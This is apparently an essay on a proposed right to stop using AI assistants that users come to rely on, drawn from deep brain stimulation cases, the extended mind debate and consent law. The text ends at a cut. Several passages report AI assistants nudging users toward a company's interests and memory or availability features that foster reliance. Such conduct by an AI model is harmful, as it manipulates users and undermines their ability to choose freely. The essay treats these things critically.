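# Reversibility and the right to disengage when AI becomes part of a person's thinking

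## What it means to think with a device, and to stop

The right to disengage is a proposed claim to be able to stop using a system that one's thinking has come to rely on, without undue burden, penalty or obstruction. The idea draws on experience with both brain implants and AI assistants. Neurologists and ethicists have followed patients whose implants changed their mood, choices or sense of who they were, and have observed what happened when the implants were switched off or removed. More recently, companies have begun to sell AI assistants that are always available, remember their users and adapt to them. Tight coupling is a long-lasting relationship in which a person's thinking relies on a system's output and the system adapts to the person. The clinical cases are older than the software ones and come with medical records. They may serve as a guide, but only to the extent that an electrode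 and a chatbot are alike.

An office manager at a small housing charity might have used the same AI assistant for two years. Each morning it sorts her messages and proposes an order for the day. She drafts letters to tenants and the council with it, and before a difficult meeting she talks through what she hopes to get. When her sister asked her to move to another city, she talked that through with the assistant too. To be free to stop using it, she would need to plan and write well enough alone to keep her job, and her employer would have to accept slower work for a while. The provider would have to let her take her notes and drafts with her. She would also have to decide whether she wanted to stop, which would be awkward if she relies on the assistant to think through such decisions.

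She would be disengaging if she ended or paused her use of the assistant. Her dependence is unwanted if she would reject it after informed reflection, or if she wants to end it but cannot do so without unacceptable loss or difficulty. The hours she spends with the assistant are not enough to show whether either condition holds.

### Deep brain stimulation

Most of the clinical cases come from deep brain stimulation (DBS). A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and connects them, by a wire under the skin, to a battery-powered generator, usually in the chest. The generator continuously sends rapid electrical pulses, and a clinician can adjust their strength and frequency from outside the body. Neurologists use DBS mainly for Parkinson's disease, essential tremor and dystonia (a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions) when drugs no longer control the symptoms well. Some centres also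 offer it for epilepsy and severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, and researchers have tested it for depression.

Ethicists study DBS because the current can affect more than the symptom. The circuits that control movement run close to others that affect mood and motivation, and a stimulator aimed at a tremor sometimes alters those too. *The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025), which analyses what a right against harmful mental interference would cover, lists apathy, compulsive behaviour and hallucinations among the possible adverse effects. A surgical lesion is permanent, but a clinician can switch the current off and compare what the same patient wants with and without it. Few other influences on a person's choices allow even this comparison, which is imperfect because the electrodes stay in the brain, the illness may have advanced since the operation, and the patient has had other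 experiences in the meantime.

### The extended mind thesis

Whether an assistant belongs in the same discussion as an implant depends partly on where one thinks the mind ends. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a suitably integrated external device can be literally part of a person's mind, and they began by comparing an implant with software. They described three people who have to judge whether shapes on a screen will fit into sockets. One rotates the shape in her head, another can press a button that rotates it on the screen, and the third, in an imagined future, has a neural implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as cognition, they asked, why should the button's work not count, when the only evident difference is that one happens inside the skull and the other outside? The computer game Tetris already has such a button.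 Players need about 300 milliseconds to choose it and turn a shape through 90 degrees, against about 1,000 to turn the shape mentally, and they often use it to find out whether a shape fits.

Clark and Chalmers' best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he finds in his notebook that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address and goes. They argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook entry plays the same role for him as her memory does for her.

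They did not extend this to every useful object. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is a constant in his life, he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, and he automatically endorses what he reads. The information is there because he consciously endorsed it at some earlier time, though they doubted whether belief strictly requires this. They answered an objection that bears on stopping, that such systems cannot count as mind because their parts are too easily separated. They argued that the coupling has to be reliable but not unbreakable, since the brain also temporarily loses capacities in sleep or drunkenness. They accepted that removing the external part would reduce competence, as removing part of the brain would.

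The office manager's assistant does well on constancy and ease of access, but endorsement is harder. Otto does not check his notebook, and a person who treated a language model that way would sooner or later be confidently misinformed. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a well-used language model fails the classical conditions because its user consults it and keeps her own judgment. Read strictly, the thesis therefore implies that a user who accepts whatever the assistant writes comes closer to having an extended mind than one who checks it. Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", from earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, which drops the demand for automatic endorsement and draws attention to atrophy of the skill that the system extends, dependency, and manipulation through the system. Oliveira (2025), in *Repensando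 as interações humano-IA por meio da mantenabilidade*, also worries about manipulation and proposes "maintainability" as a further condition to guard against unintended shifts in people's aims and choices.

Other philosophers reject the thesis outright. Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Being connected to a thinking person, they argue, does not make a thing part of that person's thinking. The neurons that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. In their view, whether a process is cognitive depends on its own nature. It must involve content whose meaning, unlike a stop sign's, does not come from social convention, and on the evidence only processes inside the brain qualify. In support, they pointed to phones, cameras and DVD players, which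 process information differently from the brain and for that reason cannot handle language.

That difference in ability no longer supports Adams and Aizawa's case, since language models do handle language. They could still reply that a model does so by principles unlike the brain's, and that its words mean something only because people use them that way. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams (a different Adams) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. But they think coupling is not enough, and that the system as a whole must also take responsibility for how it handles meanings. When the office manager signs a letter that the assistant drafted, she answers for it, and it is not obvious that any larger system does.

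Clark returned to the subject in 2025 to consider generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on repetitive information-seeking with AI, he argues that such systems can in principle function as parts of an extended mind, and that people therefore need "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading their own. In 1998, the notebook qualified as part of its user's mind partly because he trusted it readily, but with generative AI, Clark wants people to be more selective about what they let into their thinking.

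In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether an outside store could extend a language model, rather than a person. They connected a model to 58 of Clark's publications and decided that it did not qualify, partly because the model already held a fair amount of information about Clark's philosophy without the store, and partly because a separate application fetched the passages, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself. Both points apply to human users too, although the paper is about the machine. It matters whether the office manager turns to the assistant or the assistant prompts her, and whether she could have managed without it, which she may not know until she stops using it.

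Even without settling the dispute, we can say something about the ethics of taking such systems away. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may in some cases have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, reach a similar conclusion from a weaker premise. They argue that even if an AI system is mere scaffolding, whoever disrupts an active reasoning environment owes a justification in proportion to what the disruption severs. This seems right, but both arguments are about removal by somebody else. They offer little to a person who wants to stop using a system and finds that she cannot, and a right to disengage has to cover her as well.

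### What stopping may restore

Reversibility is the degree to which stopping restores what was there before. Cassinadri notes that medical ethics already classifies harms by reversibility, magnitude, severity and duration. For a device that takes part in thinking, reversibility covers at least four things: function, preferences, sense of self and circumstances. Each can come back without the others, or not at all. This division is a way to order the cases and does not come from an established theory. It overlaps with Cassinadri's distinction between harm to what a person can do and harm to what a person experiences.

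Function is what someone is able to do. When the current stops, a tremor that it had suppressed usually returns, so for the patient "what was there before" is the illness. Stopping can therefore be a success in the technical sense and a disaster for the patient. The office manager could write letters before she used the software, and the worry is that this ability has faded from disuse, so a full return to her earlier state would be good news.

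Preferences are a less clear-cut case. If two years of conversation have changed the office manager's idea of a good life, closing the account will not bring back her old view, and it is far from clear that it should. Books and friends also change people's minds, and nobody asks for those changes to be reversed. We would want to know whether she still holds the new view when she considers it without the assistant, and whether she minds how she came by it.

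Some patients feel that a device has made them someone else, while others feel that it has restored who they were. For the second group, switching the device off takes away the self they recognise, even if every measurable capacity is the same as before surgery.

Circumstances are everything outside the head, such as money, work, relationships and legal commitments. A patient who spends his savings while stimulation has made him reckless does not get them back when a neurologist lowers the current. The office manager's employer may have shortened deadlines or left a colleague's post unfilled, assuming that she has the assistant. She could then find it hard to stop even if her skills and wishes were intact, and a clinical examination would not detect this.

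### Influence by current and influence by language

The two technologies differ mainly in how they reach a person. A stimulator acts on brain tissue with a current that the patient does not receive as a message and cannot answer. An assistant works through language, which its user reads and can in principle doubt, check or ignore.

The legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel, whose account Cassinadri reviews, built a moral distinction on this. They called an influence direct if it reaches the brain by some route other than the senses, as DBS and psychoactive drugs do, and indirect if the person perceives it and processes it psychologically, as with conversation or psychotherapy. They thought the difference important because it affects control, by which they meant the ability to detect, filter, engage with and counteract an influence.

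If control is the reason, though, the route an influence takes is only a rough sign of it. Zohny and colleagues, also in Cassinadri's review, imagine an interface that records information from one brain and delivers it to another by stimulation. The receiver perceives the information much as she would something she heard, so she can weigh it and reject it even though it reached her brain directly. Cassinadri gives the opposite example of a chemist whose perfume makes everyone who smells it fall in love with him. The perfume acts through the sense of smell, but people cannot weigh its influence and reject it. He therefore adopts the philosopher Thomas Douglas's category of bypassing influences, which do not engage a person's autonomous and rational thought, however they reach the person. But philosophers disagree about what rational control is, and Cassinadri concedes that no clear threshold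 separates a trivial bypassing influence from a serious one.

Where the hardware sits is also a separate matter. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) compares two devices meant to improve attention, one that stimulates the brain and one that only alerts the wearer when her mind has wandered. The second is a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity and turns it into a signal. A seizure-warning implant that one patient did not want removed also worked this way, influencing her by giving her information even though it sat inside her skull.

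Some of what an assistant does is closer to the stimulator when judged by rational control. The office manager can question any sentence in a draft, but she is less likely to question the option that the assistant left out, or the order in which it listed her morning's tasks. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that AI already shapes what people attend to before they begin to deliberate, and they warn of "cognitive surrender", the unreflective handing over of judgment. Their position paper does not measure how often this happens. Erler and Müller also worry that a company could programme an adviser to nudge users towards whatever suits the company. They want such systems to give a detailed justification for every recommendation, which would help users who read it.

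The patient does have some control over the stimulator. He cannot dispute individual pulses, but he agrees to the treatment, discusses the settings with a neurologist and can ask for different ones. The office manager can dispute everything the assistant writes but has little say over the system that writes it. Bye and Kuhlmann report that providers often route messages they flag as sensitive to a different model mid-conversation. The comparison with DBS is therefore weakest for a user who habitually checks and argues, and it gets stronger as she stops doing so or as the provider changes things she cannot see.

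### Continual use in 2026

Survey figures give a rough idea of how many people are in a position like the office manager's. According to Pew Research Center data cited by Margondai and colleagues, 21% of US workers did at least some of their work with AI by late 2025, up from 16% a year earlier, and 31% of adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. These figures are a year old, and people can interact with AI without thinking with it.

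AI products have moved, unevenly, towards tighter coupling with their users. Bye and Kuhlmann describe persistent memory as a former research problem that is now a product feature. The amount of text a model can take in at once has also grown by orders of magnitude. They argue that the memory keeps a model of the user, which serves personalisation and helps to bring her back. Conversations are more fragile. Providers advise people to start afresh when a chat grows long, and when it reaches the length limit, the system either closes it or replaces the earlier part with a summary. The assistant may retain the office manager's preference for short letters but lose the reasoning behind her decision in March not to move.

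Personalisation makes switching harder. Gutoreva and colleagues describe systems that build up a representation of one user's preferences, habits and ways of reasoning, and that change as she changes. Two people who began with the same assistant will have rather different ones after a year or two, and a rival product will start without what either assistant has built up. Constant availability also matters to users. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of emotional support that drew on diaries, interviews and chat transcripts, participants often named it as a reason for relying on AI, and the systems repeatedly gave twelve of them reminders along the lines of "I'm here whenever you need to talk". Bye and Kuhlmann point to pressure in the other direction, from published rules that tell an assistant to discourage emotional reliance and from interfaces that suggest taking a break.

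Assistants have also begun to act on their users' behalf. Agents, which carry out long chains of steps with other software, now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the charity's office, an agent might book repairs and chase unpaid invoices without being asked each time. If the office manager then stopped using it, she would have to go back to thinking alone, and also find out what the agent had been doing and take that work over or pass it on. She may never have done some of it herself.

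## The patient who could consent only with the stimulator off

If the office manager ever considers giving up her assistant, she will probably still be relying on it to think things through. A Dutch patient with a brain stimulator faced an extreme form of this difficulty. He had the capacity to decide about his treatment only while the stimulator was off, and in that state he chose to have it on.

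### A choice between two institutions

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. Three years later he was in hospital with mania, a state of abnormally high energy and confidence in which people often do not notice anything is wrong. The stimulation had caused the mania, and a mood-stabilising drug did not help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts. His doctors considered him incompetent to decide about his treatment.

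Adjusting the stimulation ended the mania and restored the man's insight and judgment, but his Parkinson's symptoms returned badly enough to confine him to bed. No intermediate setting gave him both movement and a clear mind. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and do everyday tasks. After a thorough ethical evaluation, his doctors let him decide with the stimulator off. He chose stimulation and the ward, and the regional psychiatric hospital then admitted him under a legal commitment, as he had wished.

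In a later article on the ethics of DBS in psychiatry, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explained that the margin between the settings gradually shrank as the disease progressed. A lower setting did too little for his movement, while a higher one left him disinhibited and impaired his judgment. When he first agreed to the operation, he could hardly have known that he would one day have to choose between the two.

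According to Horstkötter and de Wert (2020), in *Ethical Considerations*, his doctors arranged to switch the stimulator off periodically so that he would regain his capacity and could review his decision. Horstkötter and de Wert do not report what he decided on those occasions.

Schermer (2011) observed in *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation* that such cases seem to be rare. Mania itself is less rare, and Schermer cites a review in which 2% to 28% of patients developed it or its milder form, hypomania, but doctors can usually find a better setting. Horstkötter and de Wert add that these effects have become far less common as surgeons have learned more about the anatomy of their targets. The Dutch case is therefore a poor guide to what a typical patient should expect. Ethicists keep returning to it because one man could be competent or incompetent within a short time, depending on a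 setting that his doctors controlled.

### Whether the choice should bind him

The case for honouring his decision is that he was competent when he made it and had lived in both conditions. Glannon (2009), in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, reads it as a choice of the lesser evil, because losing control of his body was worse for the patient than mania. Other people would choose differently. Glannon mentions Sigmund Freud, who for years refused anything stronger than aspirin for a painful cancer of the mouth because he wanted to think clearly. Doctors who overruled the Dutch patient would have replaced his ranking of movement and clarity with their own, and medicine has no scale for comparing the two.

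Glannon argues that the man had the capacity to decide despite being bedridden and having only two bad options. His reasons are that the patient showed no obvious emotional impairment, that mild depression does not by itself remove the capacity to decide, and that a desperate person can still choose rationally. This seems right about capacity, but the off state was not neutral, because with the current off the man was deciding while experiencing the full symptoms of his disease.

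A more serious objection is that he used his autonomy to give it up. Once the stimulation resumed, he could no longer competently agree to it, refuse it or change his mind. Glannon compares the decision with an advance directive, a competent person's instructions for treatment after he loses the capacity to decide. Someone who writes one in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease will lose capacity gradually and permanently. The Dutch patient's choice removed his capacity at once, a side effect he accepted but did not seek. But his doctors could restore it by turning off the current and ask him again, so they had less reason to rely on his earlier instruction.

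Glannon therefore thinks the team had a duty to offer him pauses in which to reconsider. He adds that if the patient, while competent, refused all future pauses, the doctors would have to respect that. Such a refusal could make sense, since every pause would have put him back in bed with severe symptoms. But it would also have taken away his only way to change his mind, so the doctors would need to be very sure he understood this.

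Glannon also considers whether a man so altered by mania can benefit from a treatment he requested before the change. He answers that the patient probably remained the same person in a weaker sense, could remember being unable to move, and felt the relief. Kraemer (2013), in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, suggests that the patient may have chosen stimulation because he felt more himself with it. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that without the patient's own testimony, this is speculation.

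A closer parallel to his decision is psychiatry's self-binding directive, or "Ulysses contract", named after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. When he is well, he asks for compulsory treatment at the first signs of mania. He hates being detained, but in his experience doctors always step in too late.

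Gergel and Owen propose that P and his clinician write a directive listing the signs that an episode is starting, such as fast speech or "bible-bashing", and the treatment he wants. If the signs appear, the clinical team offers him that treatment. If he refuses, they assess his capacity, using the directive as evidence, and treat him against his will only if he lacks capacity. He can revoke the directive whenever he has capacity.

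Others would make such contracts stricter. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes the usual proposal as one doctors would enforce even though the patient is most likely legally competent by then. Gergel and Owen criticise the 2008 Dutch law on similar grounds, because it did not make treatment depend on a finding of incapacity. Under one woman's directive, doctors could detain and treat her for six weeks if she showed two of eight signs, which included buying presents and inviting people to dinner, things a healthy person might also do.

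P would bind himself to a treatment that restores his judgment, whereas the Dutch man with Parkinson's disease accepted one that took his away. P can also withdraw his directive once an episode ends, but the Dutch patient would regain capacity only if someone else turned down the current. Gergel and Owen justify P's authority over his manic self partly on the grounds that he holds his ordinary values for most of his life. This argument weakens over time for the Dutch patient, because each year of stimulation increases the share of his life he has spent manic.

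Schermer notes reports of patients whom stimulation had made manic and who refused any change to the settings because they did not realise they were ill. If the man was like them, he would have agreed with his own decision about the stimulation while it was on, and would have been more likely to object to being kept on the ward. His competent consent would then have served mainly to justify his confinement. That is a lot to justify with a single decision, and it is the best reason for the periodic reviews.

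On balance, his choice deserved respect as an instruction that stayed in force between reviews. Richter would allow patients with implants to leave similar instructions for an untreatable manic state, but not for every change of character. If a patient treats everyone badly after the operation but is still competent, Richter thinks removing the device would be too intrusive, even if the patient asked for this beforehand. This limit is sensible because a competent patient can make the decision himself, without relying on his earlier request.

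### Checking a decision in both states

The Dutch doctors discovered their patient's two states while trying to treat his mania. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, want clinicians to look for on/off discrepancies routinely. An on/off discrepancy is a difference in a person's capacity to decide, or in what the person chooses, between when the device is on and when it is off.

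In England and Wales, for example, clinicians presume under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 that anyone over 16 can make their own medical decisions. If they have reason for doubt, they ask whether the patient can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. If the patient cannot, they then ask whether an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause. They assess each decision separately, so a patient may be able to make a simple choice but not a complicated one.

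Meier and D'Sa call it a threshold effect when stimulation causes a patient to gain or lose capacity. The Dutch patient lacked capacity with the stimulator on. Margaret, a 52-year-old whom Meier and D'Sa invented, lacks it with the stimulator off, because her epileptic seizures return and she struggles to retain and weigh what the doctors tell her. A supra-threshold effect occurs when a patient has capacity in both states but chooses differently in each. Existing procedures largely miss this, because a clinician who finds that a patient has capacity in one state has no reason to ask for her decision again in the other.

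The clinician first checks capacity. If a patient with a stimulator seems unable to decide, the clinician switches the device on or off at least once and tests again. Meier and D'Sa think this is worth trying even if it is unlikely to work, because the Act requires all practicable steps to help a patient decide. Once the patient has capacity, the clinician offers to ask the question again with the device in the opposite state. If the device was on, they first wait for its effects to fade after it is switched off. This washout period can last up to a few hours. If the two answers match, the clinician need not look further.

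Many psychiatric drugs stay in the body too long for such a check, although Meier and D'Sa would consider it for short-acting ones such as methylphenidate. They are more cautious about patients who have DBS for a psychiatric illness, because switching the stimulator off could cause extreme distress or put someone in danger. They also insist that a competent patient may refuse a change of settings without losing the right to decide, and that having a stimulator is not in itself a reason to doubt anyone's capacity.

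It is unclear how many patients would give two different answers. Most of the research Meier and D'Sa cite is about things that influence a decision, such as mood, risk tolerance and the number of factors a person can consider. This research makes supra-threshold effects plausible but does not show how often someone would choose a different operation.

### Ruth and her two operations

Meier and D'Sa invented Ruth to show what a supra-threshold effect would look like. Ruth has Parkinson's disease and a stimulator that helps her move but lowers her mood. She learns that she has bowel cancer. The simpler operation would form a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties. This would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. Her surgeons can also attempt a harder operation to remove the tumour and any affected lymph nodes, and perhaps rejoin the bowel.

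Ruth attends the first consultation with the stimulator on. She understands both operations and passes the legal tests for each decision. But she is pessimistic, finds the risks of the harder operation unacceptable and does not think she could tolerate the recovery. Normally the surgeons would accept this and prepare for the stoma.

Ruth suspects the stimulator is affecting her, so she comes to the second consultation with it off. She again has capacity, which rules out a threshold effect. But her mood is better, and she is more confident about the harder operation. The surgeons now have two competent, well-informed answers from her and can act on only one.

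Meier and D'Sa set out five strategies for such a conflict. They do not apply them to Ruth, but the rough implications of each for her case are easy to see.

The surgeons could follow the answer she gave in her usual state. If her stimulator is normally on, she would have the stoma. She would probably recover in that same state, so she would be more likely to stand by her decision. But this assumes that her usual state will stay the same. If her neurologist later had to reduce the stimulation, she might wish she had chosen the harder operation, and by then the cancer would be further advanced.

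Following her latest decision would lead to the harder operation. Doctors do something close to this now, and it normally gives a patient the most time to reflect and gather advice. But Ruth may have spent only a few hours in the state in which she made that decision. If she had attended the two consultations in the opposite order, the same rule would have led to the stoma.

Her earliest decision was for the stoma. Following the earliest decision will often give the same result as following the usual state, because patients usually come to a first consultation in their ordinary state. But the timing is arbitrary, since the date of a first consultation has nothing to do with the settings of her stimulator. It also gives her the least time to think. Because the law allows a competent patient to change her mind, Parliament would have to create a new mechanism before an earlier decision could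 override a later one.

A more ambitious strategy is to confront Ruth with her own reasoning. The surgeons would ask her in each state what she wants and why, and write down her answers word for word. After the second decision, they would show her what she said the first time and ask whether it changes her mind. Meier and D'Sa expect this to give the most detailed picture of what a patient wants, but it would take a lot of clinicians' time and may still end in disagreement.

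Finally, the surgeons could redesign the treatments until Ruth chooses the same one in both states. More help during recovery, for instance, might make the harder operation bearable even when her mood is low. But there are medical limits to what they can change, and if they adjust the options too far, she may be left with a single plan and no choice but to accept it.

Meier and D'Sa do not rank the five, because a ranking would depend on a theory of which preferences are authentic, and philosophers disagree about that. For Ruth, redesigning the offer seems the best place to start, since nobody has to declare one of her two states the real one. If that failed, her surgeons could confront her with her reasons. Her neurologist could also look for a setting that spares her mood, although the Dutch case shows that there may not be one. Getting the answer right the first time matters more for her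 than it did for the Dutch patient, who could reconsider at the next pause. She cannot undo an operation, and a cancer left in place may become inoperable.

### No neutral state and no clean return

If Ruth, with the stimulator off, read the reasons she gave with it on, she would be judging her pessimism from a more confident mood. To be fair to both states, the surgeons would have to switch the stimulator on again and let her judge her confidence while her mood was low. If her answers still differed, there would be no third state in which she could settle the matter, because she is always either under the stimulator's influence or not.

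Meier and D'Sa reject the idea that the off state is neutral because nothing artificial is acting on her. Over time an implant can become part of who someone is, and what she wants under stimulation may sometimes be what she authentically wants. Her illness also influences her. Introspection does not help much, since people often cannot tell the effects of the current from their own reasoning and combine the two into an account that seems coherent to them.

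An outsider might judge which answer fits better with the rest of Ruth's life. But most clinicians do not know a patient well enough to notice subtle changes, and the patient may not be able to describe them. A sister or husband might judge better, but relatives bring their own concerns to the decision, and since Ruth is competent, they could take part only with her consent.

Memory is the other problem. DBS in most parts of the brain is not known to affect memory, so at the second consultation Ruth remembers being pessimistic at the first and turning down the harder operation, even if she now feels differently about it. Switching the current off therefore does not return her to how she was before she considered the question with it on. Researchers who study many patients can vary the order of the two states and average out the effect of order, but Ruth has only one first consultation. The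 Dutch patient, too, would have come to each review with memories of the ward.

These problems limit what a check can prove. If Ruth gives the same answer twice, she may just be sticking to what she said before. If she gives different answers, her doctors still won't know which one to follow. But the check is useful because a patient can learn from it that her choice changes with the device. That is important for her to know, and she would not have learned it through existing procedures.

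Even this comparison may become harder over time. The electrodes permanently scar the tissue around them, and stimulation may cause small lasting changes in the brain. Meier and D'Sa think it is conceivable that effects that were fully reversible at first become partly or wholly permanent after some unknown period. The patient's state with the stimulator off would then no longer resemble their condition before surgery, and a check would compare two states that stimulation had shaped.

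Meier and D'Sa connect this with consent, which normally implies that one can withdraw it. A patient in this position could still ask his doctors to stop, but he would be making the request with a brain that the treatment had altered, and stopping would not give him back what he had before. They therefore want doctors to warn patients of this possibility, although the long-term effects of DBS are poorly understood and nobody can yet quantify the risk.

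### Consent to go on

There is also a more ordinary way for patients to lose control over whether to continue treatment. Leentjens and colleagues point out that someone taking a drug can skip a dose and someone in psychotherapy can ignore the advice, but patients with DBS depend largely on their doctors to adjust the settings. If a patient cannot stop treatment without another person's help, his continued use is weak evidence that he still agrees to it.

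In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) compares ways people might increase their intelligence to keep up with advanced AI, including a two-way link between the brain and a computer and the addition of brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura assumes that any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid "must be performed by the user's brain".

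A machine alone therefore cannot consent for its user, and a brain alone can consent only within its natural capacity, Φ. When brain and machine work together, Kitamura writes the processing available for consent as *g*(Φ, *F*), where *F* is the information that passes between them and *g* rises with both quantities. Since the brain has to handle all of this information, *F* cannot exceed Φ, and the total cannot exceed *g*(Φ, Φ). A faster computer does not raise this limit, but added organoids do, because Kitamura counts them as part of the brain.

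The Dutch patient's case shows that consent can be worthless even when the thinking behind it takes place in the person's own brain. All the thinking he did while manic took place in his, since the stimulator processed no information about debts or nursing homes. His doctors still had good reason to consider him incompetent. The case does not refute Kitamura's condition, which is necessary for valid consent but not sufficient.

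The condition may also be too strict. A patient with a poor memory might write down what the surgeon tells her and read her notes before deciding. Retaining information is one of the four abilities in the legal test, and the notebook does some of the retaining for her, yet few people would call her consent invalid. Kitamura could reply that the notebook does not "directly" determine whether her consent is valid, but that reply depends on which steps count as direct, and the proposal does not list them. Anyone who accepts the extended mind thesis would also ask why the skull should be the boundary.

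The difficulty is clearer in Kitamura's discussion of organoids. Kitamura assumes that the risk to a person's identity grows with the size of the added tissue, but also concludes that such tissue removes any limit on authentic consent. If both claims are true, someone with a very large organoid would have the greatest capacity to consent and the least certainty that the consent was her own.

The idea of a limit is still useful. People can approve only what they can take in, however much a machine has worked out for them. If an agent put four hundred decisions a day in front of the office manager, she might click "approve" on each after considering almost none of them. It matters that she can understand and weigh the important decisions and say no, whether she relies on her memory, a notebook or a colleague.

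The clinical cases suggest further conditions for consent when the person is already coupled to the system. Before she comes to rely on it, she should be told that it may change what she wants and that stopping may become harder. Where a safe pause is possible, someone should offer her one so that she can reconsider, and she should be free to decline. If the system can take away her capacity to ask for a pause, somebody else must have the duty to arrange it, as the Dutch doctors did. Her consent also has to be open to renewal, because her agreement from two years ago is weak evidence that she consents now if the system has changed since, or if she has changed with it.

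These conditions do not require her to decide without the system. Margaret could not meet the legal test with her stimulator off, and ignoring her decisions because she needs the stimulator to make them would be perverse. The office manager might likewise think better with her assistant and reasonably choose to keep it. But her decision would be hard to rely on if she had only ever considered the question with the assistant's help and did not know what she would say without it.

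## Patients who say that stimulation changed who they are

The Dutch patient's doctors could easily tell his manic state from his sober one. Most people with a stimulator change far less than he did and keep their capacity to decide. But some say they are no longer the person who went into surgery, and others say they are finally the person they were before they fell ill. Both are forms of self-estrangement, in which patients experience an involuntary change in who they are, as either a loss or a restoration. Standard clinical scales tend not to detect it, so most of what we know comes from interviews.

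### Loss and restoration

For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease, one to six years after their operations. Eight described some self-estrangement, usually intermittent. Four others, who had never felt that the disease intruded on their lives, did not feel estranged after surgery. The remaining five had felt alienated by their illness, but their accounts of life since the operation were too unclear to classify. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that patients who felt more alienated by their illness felt more estranged after the operation. This is a hypothesis to test on a larger group, because the study had so few patients and all of them were recalling how they had felt years earlier.

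The worst case was Patient 04, a woman who developed mania and attempted suicide after surgery. "I can't be the real me anymore," she said, and her children told her they did not recognise her because she was so impulsive and kept changing her mind. When the interviewer asked whether the implant felt like part of her, she said she hated it and wished she could pull it out. Gilbert and colleagues call this deteriorative estrangement and associate it with a loss of control.

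Restorative estrangement was more common, but it was seldom purely pleasant. One man said that stimulation had "restored who you are", but he also had emotional outbursts, which he called "emotional incontinence" and wanted stopped. A 54-year-old woman who felt 15 years younger tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that relief from symptoms can distort patients' idea of what they can do.

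Restoration is even more prominent among patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), whose intrusive thoughts and rituals can fill almost every waking hour. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 of these patients in Amsterdam, six months to seven and a half years after surgery. The researchers deliberately left "personality" undefined and asked whether patients felt they had changed as a person. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. The researchers chose participants for variety, so these numbers do not measure how common each experience is. The patients also received cognitive behavioural therapy, which may have caused some of the changes.

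The question of whether stimulation had changed who they were turned out to be ambiguous. One patient would answer "yes, totally" and another "not at all", and both would mean that without the disorder they were now who they really were. De Haan and colleagues think some people judge by how they behave with others, and some by their convictions and outlook. Most of their participants had changed in behaviour but not in convictions. A man they call Peter said he was the same person, but wondered "Is that me?" when he heard himself accept an invitation.

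Some patients disliked a change and still thought it was truly theirs. Most of Janet's symptoms went away, and she began to speak her mind, which lost her several friends. She could no longer concentrate on a magazine, and she was less interested in other people, which bothered her. Yet she thought this was who she was, and that the disorder had made her adapt too much to others. Another woman, however, felt as if a sudden rise in her sexual desire belonged to someone standing next to her. It stopped when her therapist changed the settings.

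Both studies relied on what patients remembered of their lives before surgery. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues avoided this in *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023) by interviewing six patients and five caregivers before the operation and again nine to eleven months after stimulation began. One patient found the second interview too much and dropped out. Before the operation, a man called Christopher (a pseudonym) worried that he might come out "like Jekyll and Hyde", with different values. Afterwards he said he was the man he had been 20 years earlier. Another patient noticed only "little sparks of who I used to be". In general, the patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before the depression, but still far from the person they wanted to be.

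A person can be comfortable with a device and still be troubled by what has happened to him since he got it. Most of the patients whom Gilbert and colleagues interviewed had stopped noticing the implant, including some who felt estranged at times. One of them talked of having charged "myself" up that morning, and also of having lost his true self. Patient 04, who hated her device, better fits the natural expectation that patients who accept the device as part of themselves will feel less estranged.

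### What relatives notice

Adrian, another of the Amsterdam patients, had lived with OCD since he was 13. Stimulation removed about 95% of his compulsions. Minutes after his doctors switched it on, someone told him he had changed completely, but he had not noticed. He now speaks of "Adrian-1" and "Adrian-2", and his taste in music has shifted from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He believes he has become the man he would have been without the disorder, partly because he catches himself doing things his father used to do.

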